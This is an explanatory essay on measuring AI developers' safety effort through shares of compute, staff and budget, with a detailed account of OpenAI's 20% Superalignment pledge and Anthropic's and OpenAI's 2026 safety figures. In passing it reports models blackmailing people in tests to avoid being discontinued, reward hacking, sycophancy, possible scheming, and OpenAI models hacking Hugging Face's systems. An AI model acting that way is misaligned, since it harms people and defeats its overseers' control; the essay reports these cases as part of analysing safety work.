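# Compute, staff and budget shares as measures of AI developers' safety effort

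## What is a safety share, and why track one?

A safety share is the fraction of an AI developer's computing power, staff or money that goes to safety work. Some developers have promised or published a safety share, and some researchers want a rule that sets a minimum. The share measures effort, not success, and people track it largely because success in AI safety is so hard to measure.

Much safety work concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Researchers who want to raise a model's abilities can train it, score it on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), change the training and score it again. Alignment researchers can't do the same, because they want to know whether a model will misbehave in real use, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that they have no direct measure of this. As proxies, they use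 staged tests of behaviour, readings from inside the model, and trials of a method on weaker and safer models. Inferring from these how the released system will act takes judgement, and competent people reach different conclusions.

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* uses a conversation to illustrate the difficulty of measuring alignment progress. Bob supposes that alignment research means finding and fixing faults such as reward hacking (a model games the test that scores it) and sycophancy (it flatters its users). Alice answers that researchers treat these faults more as test cases for a general solution. She would welcome a method that fixed reward hacking but not sycophancy, but she could not call it real progress on alignment without knowing how it worked. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a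 circular problem in which researchers could build a better proxy for their goal if they could reliably measure the gap between the two, but they have no such measure.

Alignment researchers can measure some things, but the available metrics are weakest in the cases that worry people most. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes one method in *Alignment is not solved*. An AI agent puts a model into a compromising scenario and tries to get it to misbehave, and another model judges the transcript. Anthropic's Claude models improved a good deal on this test over six months of 2025. Leike calls it the best alignment metric so far but also "very imperfect", and he expects many current approaches to work less well once people can no longer follow what models do. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) raises a worse possibility. If models began to scheme, hiding their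 aims behind good behaviour, their alignment would become hard even to measure, because they already understand their own situation quite well.

Resources are easier to count because chip use is logged and staff are on a payroll. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists the allocation of computing power as one of three measurements for the public to follow. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes one of the company's reasons, that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

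### What developers do with their compute

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip running for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day supply 24,000 GPU-hours. Because chips differ in speed, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes converting each chip's hours to a common standard, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, before adding them up.

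One large use of compute is external inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests, for example through a chat website or other companies' software. Research compute goes to research and development, which includes far more than training the next product. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, found that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Companies also run their own models internally to write code or test other models, and Dean and Larsen distinguish this internal inference from external inference.

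Research compute can be divided further by purpose. Capability research makes models more capable, by training stronger ones and testing better methods and data. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm, for example by looking for deceptive behaviour and finding the training data that removes it. People disagree about where the boundary lies. Westover and Sheffield (2026) think, in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, that it is too fuzzy for any definition to track whether an activity will improve capabilities.

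Safety research competes with a developer's other uses of compute for the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model of this competition, in which a unit of compute used for safety research neither serves a customer nor advances the models. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic says that all its computing power forms one "fungible pool", so the company can switch capacity between serving customers, running its own internal tools, doing research and building new models. Managers therefore choose how much of the pool goes to safety, and they can revise that choice.

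### From inputs to outcomes

Several steps lie between a resource and a safer model. Chips, staff and money are inputs. They support activities, such as experiments and tests, which produce outputs, such as papers, training datasets and monitoring tools. The intended outcomes are models that misbehave less, or do less damage when they do.

In an example from Leike's essay, many models of early 2025 would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being discontinued. Anthropic's researchers produced some training examples, prompts and data for scoring responses, and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero. The GPU-hours behind the work would be an input indicator, the new training data was an output, and the rate of misbehaviour was an outcome indicator, though only a laboratory proxy for behaviour in real use. Leike describes the interventions as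 simple, and a count of GPU-hours would not have shown how well they worked. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions an outcome in the full sense, an episode in which OpenAI found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

Outputs are appealing to count because companies publish them. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* estimates the safety portion of three developers' publications by having a language model sort the titles. But the companies publish in different ways, and the essay warns against comparing them directly. Google DeepMind's list is an index of papers, which is not equivalent to posts on the front page of a company website. It is also impossible to tell from a title how much work went into the publication.

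The compute, staff and money shares all sit at the very start of the chain, and they have different blind spots.

A compute share reflects the scale of experiments and automated work, but it largely misses research that people do mainly by thinking. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A mathematician who spends a year on a theory of deception in AI systems uses almost no computing power, so that work barely adds to the share.

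A staff share, the fraction of employees or researchers who do safety work, includes that mathematician. But it counts a beginner the same as a team leader, doesn't settle how to count people who spend only part of their week on safety, and doesn't show whether the safety team gets the chips it needs. It also leaves out AI agents, even as software takes over research tasks. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working simultaneously on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

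A budget share is the broadest measure because it counts both chips and salaries in money, but price changes distort it. If chips get cheaper while salaries rise, a safety team that depends mainly on people will take a growing share of the budget without doing any more work. Epoch AI also warns that spending on compute differs from the amount of computation performed, because training runs and research often use chips with different efficiency. The available figures may also not give outsiders the split they need. When Epoch AI broke down developers' spending, it could not separate Anthropic's staffing costs from its other expenses.

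In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track researcher headcount, the distribution of compute and the capital share of research spending, all of which they rate as relatively straightforward to collect. They want to measure how far AI is taking over AI research, but their advice also applies to safety effort. No single metric tracks either one perfectly, and several together can compensate for one another's flaws. For example, if safety's share of compute rose while its share of staff fell, an observer could ask whether agents had replaced people or the company had reclassified one large computing job as safety work.

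### Numerator, base and period

To check a safety share or compare it with another, readers need to know its numerator (the amount that went to safety), its base (the total that amount is divided by) and the time period it covers.

Take an invented developer that has 100 units of compute in a given month. It uses 45 to serve customers, 50 for capability research and 5 for safety research. (Gan's model starts from the same split.)

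| Base | Calculation | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 5 ÷ 100 | 5% |
| Research compute | 5 ÷ (50 + 5) | 9.1% |

Both figures are correct, but the company will probably prefer to cite 9.1% and its critics 5%. Now suppose the company adds 45 units the next month to serve customers and leaves its research compute unchanged. Safety falls to 3.4% of all compute (5 out of 145) but stays at 9.1% of research compute. A critic who saw only the drop from 5% to 3.4% might wrongly accuse the company of cutting safety research.

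It is not always clear what counts as "all compute." Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it is debatable whether a developer's total should include the chips of cloud companies that host its models and share the revenue with it, as happens with OpenAI and Anthropic. It is also unclear whether to count idle chips. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, 7% of compute is idle, 64% goes to capability research, 4% goes to research with minimal effects on capability, and another 4% runs classifiers that watch for misuse by customers. Safety's share of all compute is 8% if the classifiers count as safety and 4% if they don't. Without the classifiers, safety's share of research compute is 5.9%.

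The measurement period matters because research comes in bursts. A company with steady total compute might give 20% of it to safety in the week before a big release and 4% in each of the other 51 weeks. Its average for the year would be 4.3%, but it could truthfully publish 20% for that one week. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks that covers the whole interval, which would make it harder to choose a favorable week.

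In Gan's scenario, a developer's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share supports twice as much safety research after half a year. Capability research at a constant 50% also doubles, and the gap between them widens from 45 units to 90. A pledge can instead cover a share of a fixed amount of compute. OpenAI's 2023 pledge, for instance, covered 20% of the compute it had secured by then. If the hypothetical developer pledged 5% of its current 100 units and its compute then doubled, those five units would make up 2.5% of the new total.

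Such qualifiers get lost easily. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic put safety work at about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July, and at 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Ghaffary's account of the same disclosure says that 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". That wording refers to all computing instead of research computing, and to monitoring instead of safety work in general, and it omits that the figures cover a single week.

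### The case for a share in a safety plan, and the case against

Suppose the invented developer promises to give safety research at least 10% of its research compute in every quarter of 2027. Because the promise includes a number and dates, anyone with access to the logs could show if the developer broke it. A statement that the company takes safety seriously can't be checked this way, and neither can a promise to make progress on alignment, because there is no agreed measure of that progress.

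Input figures are also available early. If managers moved chips from the safety team to a product launch, a fortnightly disclosure would show the shift long before anyone could tell whether it had made the models worse. Outsiders can at least approximate a developer's total compute, the base of the compute share, for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the compute capacity of five leading developers.

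People who want to slow AI development also have reason to track where compute goes. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog edition of their proposal, argue that any real slowdown must either reduce an input, such as training compute, experiment compute or labour, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. Verified compute records would help show whether a company had kept a promise to slow down.

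However, a developer can raise its safety share by putting more resources into safety, whether or not they lead to better research. The invented developer's share of 9.1% is just short of what it promised, and it could close the gap by moving half a unit of compute from capability research to safety. That half unit might let good researchers try something new, or it might run an old test a few thousand more times, but the share would be the same. Greater efficiency can even lower the share. If the safety team learned to do all its present work with half the compute, and nothing else changed, its share of research compute would drop to 4.8%, and the company would fall further short of its target.

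Targets also change behaviour. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and Dean and Larsen name this among the risks of their own scheme. They add that it can happen without explicit deception, particularly when a company uses outside compute or classes capability work as something else. Such relabelling changes only what the company reports, but a target could also change the research itself. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* takes up Dotan and Milli's argument that benchmarks shape what a field counts as progress. A compute target could similarly draw safety teams towards projects that use many chips and away from mathematical theory.

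The strength of these objections depends on how easily a developer can relabel other work as safety work, and on whether extra compute or staff usually improves safety. If relabelling is hard and extra resources do help, even a crude count of resources is useful. Otherwise, a developer could meet its target every quarter without its models becoming any safer.

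## What became of OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute?

OpenAI made the promise on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a new team. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then its head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

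The plan needed a lot of compute, though much of it only later. The team wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, then run it at scale to work out how to align superintelligence. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said he hoped to know within two years which techniques could align the automated researcher and to have mostly finished building it within three, leaving the fourth year to use it on aligning superintelligence.

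Leike explained some of the promise's terms in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast a few weeks after the announcement. "Secured to date" meant the compute OpenAI could already use plus what it had on order. The compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and Leike thought another team that was good at running methods at scale might use a lot of it. Wiblin also relayed a listener's worry that OpenAI's compute would keep growing, so 20% of the 2023 amount might end up small. Leike answered that people should compare the promise with OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment instead of its spending on capabilities. He said the promise was much more than a threefold increase on that earlier investment.

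### The team's ten months

In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) describes how the team got its compute, based on accounts from about six unnamed people who knew the team's work. They said the team had no separate reserve and drew on the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known inside OpenAI as "flex" compute. The sources said leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests, even though its total compute never came close to 20%.

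One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that compute became harder to get after this, while another said the team had struggled for it from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever's departure also left the team without the only member influential enough to argue successfully for its compute.

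Sutskever and Leike announced in the same week of May 2024 that they were leaving. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. The company reassigned the team's remaining members, about 25 people. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had focused on long-term risks had left by August 2024.

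Leike's posts are the only evidence here from a named insider. They support the claim that the team was short of compute, but in the passages Kahn quotes, Leike gives no percentage and doesn't mention the 20% promise. The claim that OpenAI fell far short of 20% comes entirely from unnamed people. They had reason to stay unnamed, because some feared for their jobs and others for their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. (Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this clause and was changing it.)

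All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team got nothing close to 20%, which makes that claim about the team fairly credible. But people who know one team's budget may not know what other teams spent on the same problem. Kahn doesn't say how much the team received. His article mentions "1% or 2%", but only as an example of how OpenAI might have scheduled its spending.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". According to Kahn, they put much more weight on testing the models under development than on theoretical work on making future models safe. In the parts he quotes, they neither confirm nor deny that the team was short of chips.

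On the day Kahn's article appeared, OpenAI (2024) published a safety update for an international AI summit in Seoul. The company described ten of its safety practices, including testing before release, monitoring for abuse and protecting elections. It said its investment in safety would only increase, but did not mention the 20% promise.

Two months later, five members of the US Senate (2024) asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honour the promise. They asked what steps the company was taking if the answer was yes, and for the actual percentage only if it was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a figure. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would "continue to uphold" the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). That implies OpenAI had been keeping it all along, which contradicts Kahn's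 sources, but Bloomberg's report of the letter includes no figure that would settle the matter.

Altman repeated the commitment in a post the next day, which Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* reproduces. A version of the commitment may still have been on OpenAI's website in May 2026, two years after the Superalignment team was disbanded. *Superalignment Research Commitment*, from the monitoring service ConductAtlas, records the text of an OpenAI safety page captured that month. If the capture is accurate, the page still described the team as though it existed. ConductAtlas only began tracking the page on the day of the capture, so the text could be old and never updated.

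The wording changed each time:

| Date and speaker | Share | Base | Work covered | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, OpenAI's announcement | 20% | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Next four years |
| July 2024, Kwon's letter as Bloomberg reports it | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | Safety-related research | Multiple years |
| August 2024, Altman's post | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |
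| May 2026, captured web page | 20% | "Our compute" | Superintelligence alignment | Not stated |

Altman opened his version with "as we said last july", as if it were the same promise, but it differs from the original in two ways. If "the computing resources" means everything OpenAI has at any given time, the amount grows with the company, and the new promise is much larger. But the new promise also covers far more kinds of work. In 2023, OpenAI described the new team's research as an addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT, misuse and bias. All of that could count as "safety efforts across the entire company".

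Leike told Filan that the practical side of alignment, which made current models behave well, had spread to many other teams and probably had more than a hundred people working on it. OpenAI could therefore have counted a lot of existing work towards Altman's version of the promise without giving superintelligence alignment any more compute.

### How the share shrinks

Even if OpenAI had kept its original promise in full, the share of its compute going to safety would have fallen as its total compute grew. How far it would have fallen depends on what "over the next four years" means.

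The promise is hard to interpret partly because a share of compute can mean a share of the chips or a share of the work they do over time. A company could let its safety researchers use a fifth of its chips for four years. Or it could give them a fifth of the work all its chips can do in one year, spread over the four years. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team which it meant. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or a small amount for three years with most of it in the fourth.

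The table compares these readings using an illustrative example in which the compute secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The example assumes that all of this compute was running from the start and that OpenAI's total then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800 units. If OpenAI reserved 20 units every year, the share of current compute in year *n* would be 20% ÷ 2^(*n*−1). The last row shows Altman's later wording.

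| What OpenAI provides | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 compute, every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 compute, every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 1% of the 2023 compute for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 20 |
| 20% of current compute, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 |

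OpenAI could describe every row as a promise of 20%, yet the largest amount is fifteen times the smallest. Under the most generous reading of the original wording, safety gets 80 of the company's 1,500 units over the four years, or 5.3%. If the company instead provides 20 units in instalments over that period, safety gets 1.3%. If total compute grew faster, tripling every year, the 20-unit reserve would be only 0.7% of the fourth year's total.

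Leike's answer to Wiblin is still somewhat persuasive, because a research group that suddenly gets several times its previous compute can run experiments it could never run before, whatever the rest of the company does. But some alignment research needs more compute as models grow. Leike's examples included running an automated method for interpreting a model's inner workings on the whole of the biggest model. If the compute needed for such a run doubled every year, a fixed 20 units would cover only an eighth as many runs in the fourth year as in the first.

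### Did OpenAI break the promise?

If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI broke the promise as most readers would have understood it. In one sentence of the announcement's first paragraph, OpenAI introduced a new team and dedicated 20% of its compute to "this effort". A reader would reasonably expect the team to have access to about that much compute, and soon. The team existed for about ten months and, by these accounts, never had access to close to that amount.

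OpenAI could contest this in two ways. It could say that the compute was for any team's work on the problem, and that other teams used some of it. The announcement does say that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin the same before any dispute arose. OpenAI could also say that most of the compute was due later. The research plan gives this some support. Leike told Wiblin that no existing method was ready to simply run at scale, and the automated researcher, which would need the most compute, was about three years away. Using the full 20% in the first year might therefore have been wasteful.

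The refused requests weaken the second defence. If the team had been short of good uses for chips, it would not have needed to keep asking for more, and its ambitious ideas would not have stalled for lack of chips. Leaders may still have planned to provide most of the compute at the end, but if so, they apparently never told the team. In his interview with Wiblin, Leike had been confident that the team could get much more compute, even beyond the 20%, if it had a good plan.

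Better records would only partly settle whether OpenAI kept its promise, because the answer also depends on how the promise is read. Suppose complete logs of OpenAI's chip use up to May 2024 showed that all its teams together had spent 3 units on superintelligence alignment. That would break a promise to provide 20 units a year. It would also fall short of a schedule of 5 units a year, which would have required a little over 4 by then. But it would be ahead of a schedule that started at 1 unit a year. Under that last reading, nobody could show a breach in 2024, because the four years end in July 2027.

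Every reading in the table requires at least 20 units by July 2027, so a smaller total for the whole company would still break the promise under all of them. To show a shortfall, an outsider would need the logs and an agreed definition of superintelligence alignment work, and OpenAI published neither with the promise. OpenAI most likely broke its promise in the ordinary sense, but the wording was loose enough for the company to keep saying otherwise.

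### What a checkable pledge needs

The dispute shows that anyone can check a compute pledge only if it specifies the total from which the share is taken, the period it covers, who receives the compute, what work qualifies, who checks, and what happens after a shortfall.

A company that pledges a percentage of its compute should define the total that the percentage refers to, and keep that definition for as long as the pledge lasts. OpenAI's original definition was fairly clear once Leike had explained it, but OpenAI never published the amount, and its later statements dropped the words "secured to date". A company that promises a fixed amount should publish it in standard units, such as H100-hours. If it promises a share of current compute, it should say whether the total includes the chips used to serve customers.

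The pledge needs a minimum for each quarter or year, as well as a start date and an end date. Otherwise, the company can put off providing nearly all of the compute until the end. If a research plan needs more compute later, the company can publish a schedule of rising minimums in advance.

To name the recipient of promised compute, a company has to say who decides how it is used. OpenAI's safety team had to request chips through the same budget process as everyone else, and the promise apparently gave it no right to them. A company could instead give the head of safety research direct control of a set quota. Chips may then sit idle when the safety team has no experiment ready, but the team could lend them out and record the loan.

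Depending on how a pledge defines qualifying work, a company may be able to meet its target by counting work it already does. In a pledge like OpenAI's, the company would have to specify whether it counts training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests or monitoring for abuse. It should also state how much qualifying work it does at the outset, so that outsiders can tell whether it later does more or only relabels existing work.

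Someone other than the company's leaders has to check the figures. Leike told Filan that his team was badly placed to audit OpenAI's models because it was part of the company, and that a real audit had to be independent. He meant safety audits of models, but the same conflict of interest applies to compute records. In Kahn's account, the leaders who turned down the team's requests also ran the company that would have had to report the shortfall.

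Finally, the company should state in the pledge what will happen if it misses its target. OpenAI set no consequence for missing the 20%. Leike did accept one for the team's research goal. He told Filan that if the team failed to solve the problem in four years, "we have to tell the public". A similar rule for compute could require a company to publish any shortfall within a month and make it up in the next quarter.

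The hypothetical developer that promised safety research at least 10% of its research compute in every quarter of 2027 has so far specified only which compute the percentage applies to and the period it covers. To complete the pledge, it could give its head of safety research control of the quota, publish a list of qualifying projects, let an outside auditor read the chip logs, and agree to disclose and make up any shortfall. Managers could still take those chips for a product launch, but they would have to disclose it within weeks.

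OpenAI's conduct shows that a public number may have little effect on a company's private decisions about chips when nothing ties those decisions to the number, though one case can't show how often developers break such promises. The number was still useful to people outside OpenAI. Without it, Leike's complaint would have been one more account of a research team that wanted more computing power. Because OpenAI had said 20%, Kahn could ask insiders how the team's actual compute compared, and five senators could ask the company whether it would keep its promise.

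## How much compute do developers now say goes to safety?

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research compute had gone to safety work during one week in July. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that a new monitoring system added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered. OpenAI's 20% may be less compute than Anthropic's 6%, because it is measured against only the monitored work rather than all research compute.

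### Anthropic's 6%

The 6% figure covers 13 to 20 July 2026 and is a share of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, which excludes the chips that served customers. Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute must therefore have been lower. If research and development took half of the company's compute that week, safety work took 3% of the total. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the disclosure, gives alignment, evaluations and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) as examples of the work counted as safety.

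To produce such a figure, a company has to divide the GPU-hours it spent on safety research by the total for all its research jobs. The hard part is deciding which jobs were safety work. KSL.com's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability when it advanced safety and capability equally. Neither that article nor EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* explains how Anthropic decided that a job served both aims equally, or whether people or a model sorted the jobs. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledged that developers have no standard method for such measurements.

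Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because of the rule about ties. To see how much such a rule can matter, suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of research compute in a week: 30 on pure safety work, 30 on work that mostly serves safety but also helps capability, 40 on work that serves both equally, and 900 on capability.

| How the developer sorts mixed work | Safety units | Safety share |
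|---|---|---|
| Equal work counts as safety | 100 | 10% |
| Half of the equal work counts as safety | 80 | 8% |
| Equal work counts as capability | 60 | 6% |
| Any work that helps capability counts as capability | 30 | 3% |

The third row follows Anthropic's rule, assuming that work mostly for safety counts wholly as safety. The last row is close to Dean and Larsen's proposed rule, which counts all research with more than minimal capability benefits as capability research. Anthropic's rule counts less work as safety than the first two rows do, but more than the last row does.

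Classification errors can also inflate a small safety share much more than they can shrink it. If the true share were about 4% and the developer mislabelled 2% of its capability compute as safety, the published figure would be about 6%. Mislabelling 2% of its safety compute as capability would lower the figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to include an estimated error rate, which could matter as much as the published figure when the share is this small.

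Anthropic warned that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. According to Infobae, it also noted that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. A share of 6% therefore doesn't show by itself that Anthropic neglects safety. The company wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. That makes sense because cutting capability research would raise safety's share of the remaining compute.

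### What one week can support

The July figure covers one week, in which Anthropic classified about one in every 17 GPU-hours of its research as safety work. Unless that classification was badly wrong, readers can rule out much larger shares for that week, such as a quarter of research compute.

One week's figure can't show whether 6% was normal, because safety's share depends partly on the company's training schedule. If the developer in the example above keeps its safety work at 60 units a week and starts a training run that uses an extra 500 units a week, safety's share drops from 6% to 4% until the run ends, even though the safety researchers have as much compute as before.

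A single reading also doesn't show how much the share varies. If weekly shares typically differed from the yearly average by 3 percentage points, a randomly chosen week could easily show 6% when the average was 3% or 9%. Averaging *n* independent, randomly chosen weeks would reduce the typical error to 3 ÷ √*n* points, or about 0.8 points for 13 weeks. Thirteen consecutive weeks would give a less precise estimate of the yearly average, because a training run can last many weeks and make neighbouring weeks alike.

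Anthropic plans to publish its new measures regularly, KSL.com reports, so the July figure could be the first in a series. If a later figure were 9%, readers would need to know that Anthropic had kept the same sorting rules and base. They would also need the amounts of compute to see whether safety work had grown or capability work had shrunk.

### What does the 12% measure?

Anthropic published a second figure for the same week, and news outlets disagree about what it means. KSL.com, Infobae and Business Today report that 12% of the compute used for research that AI carried out or directed went to safety. EconoTimes instead reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of all the company's research compute, which would mean the figure doesn't measure safety's share.

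The first reading is much more likely. Ghaffary got the base wrong, as shown earlier, but she too treated 6% and 12% as safety shares for different types of research. This agreement isn't proof, because all these writers were describing the same post. The EconoTimes reading is still possible, because EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and setting such a limit would require knowing the agents' current share.

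Under both readings, safety work took 60 of the 1,000 units of research compute. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research used 120 units, of which anywhere from none to 60 went to safety. If the other outlets are right, AI-driven research used an unknown number of units, 12% of which went to safety.

The more likely reading does put a limit on that unknown number. Let *a* be the fraction of research compute that went to AI-driven research, and *s* the safety share of the remaining research. If both of Anthropic's figures use the same sorting rules, then:

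6% = 12% × *a* + *s* × (1 − *a*)

Since *s* can't be negative, *a* can't be more than about one half. The table gives some of the possibilities.

| AI-driven part of research compute | Safety share of AI-driven research | Safety share of other research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 12% | 4% |
| 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 50% | 12% | 0% |

In every row, safety has a larger share of AI-driven research than of other research. This may be because Anthropic gave its agents a lot of safety work. The gap could also arise if the largest training runs counted as human-led, because their compute would then increase the total for other research, lowering safety's share of it, and leave the total for AI-driven research small.

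It is also unclear which compute counts as AI-driven research. An agent might use 10 GPU-hours to plan an experiment and then launch a training job that takes 1,000. Infobae refers to compute "guided" by agents, which seems to include the training job, while a narrower definition would count only the 10 GPU-hours of planning. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record which agent started each research job, so an analyst could calculate the share under either definition.

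A reader who sees only "12% of compute" could easily conclude that Anthropic devotes twice as much compute to safety as it does. The 6% already includes the compute behind the 12%, so adding the two figures to get 18% would count that compute twice.

### OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead

In August 2026, the month after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. In *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost "of what it covers", and that OpenAI won't bill customers for it.

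An overhead here is the extra compute that monitoring adds to a job. If a monitored job takes 100 GPU-hours, monitoring takes about 20 more, or about 16.7% of the combined 120. To work out monitoring's share of all OpenAI's compute, a reader would need to know how much of the company's work the system covers.

| Part of OpenAI's other compute that the system monitors | Monitoring's share of total compute |
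|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

The coverage has probably grown since August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes monitoring of frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. We still can't tell which row of the table applies, because settings differ in how much compute they use, and one busy product could use more chips than a dozen internal tools. The August rate also may not apply in November, since a company can monitor some work with a model that uses less compute or check it less closely.

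The same monitoring can look large or small depending on what it is compared with. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, the classifiers that check for misuse take 4% of all compute, and serving customers takes 21%. The company could truthfully report that the classifiers use 4% of its compute, or that they add 19% to the compute used to serve customers.

Overheads also grow differently from research compute. If customers and staff double their use of a monitored model, the compute for monitoring roughly doubles, without anyone deciding to put more into safety. A research team's compute grows only if managers allow it. People disagree about whether monitoring counts as safety work, but even those who count it should keep it separate from research when they compare developers.

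OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% was for research on aligning superintelligence, so the monitoring figure doesn't count towards it. Monitoring today's models could count only towards Altman's more loosely worded 2024 version.

### A pause can raise the share too

OpenAI also slowed some of its training. According to Constantin, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety.

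These steps probably raised safety's share of OpenAI's research compute for a while, but the pause alone can cause part of such a rise. The invented developer uses 50 units for capability research and 5 for safety research. If it halts half of its capability research and leaves those chips idle, safety's share of the research compute in use rises from 9.1% to 16.7% with no extra safety work. If it then gives safety 5 of the 25 idle units, the share rises to 28.6%.

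A shift stated as a percentage can still be ambiguous. Suppose the same developer has 100 units in all and announces that it has moved "10% of compute" from capability research to safety. This could mean 10% of all its compute, which would take safety from 5 units to 15, or 10% of the compute it used for capability research, which would take safety to 10. Under either meaning, readers would need to know that safety started with 5 units to work out the new level. They would also need to know how long the move lasted, because two weeks at 15 units adds less over a year than a permanent increase of one unit.

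### Why the figures don't form a ranking

The table sets out the published figures side by side, with the more likely meaning of the 12%.

| Figure | Numerator | Base | Period | Source | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about 6% | Safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations | Compute for AI research and development | 13–20 July 2026 | KSL.com, Infobae | Planned, but not in place when Anthropic published |
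| Anthropic, about 12% | Safety work within AI-driven research | Compute for AI-driven research | 13–20 July 2026 | KSL.com, Infobae | Planned, but not in place when Anthropic published |
| OpenAI, about 20% | Monitoring | Compute cost of the monitored work | Announced in August 2026, with no measurement period in Constantin's account | Constantin | OpenAI's own figure |

OpenAI's figure is the largest in the table, but the order could reverse if all the figures were shares of the same base. Suppose two developers each use 1,000 units of compute for research. The first gives 6% of that, or 60 units, to safety research. The second adds monitoring that uses 20% as much compute as the work it covers. Monitoring only the riskiest 100 units of work would take 20 units, a third of what the first developer gives to safety research. Monitoring 300 units would take 60, and monitoring all 1,000 would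 take 200.

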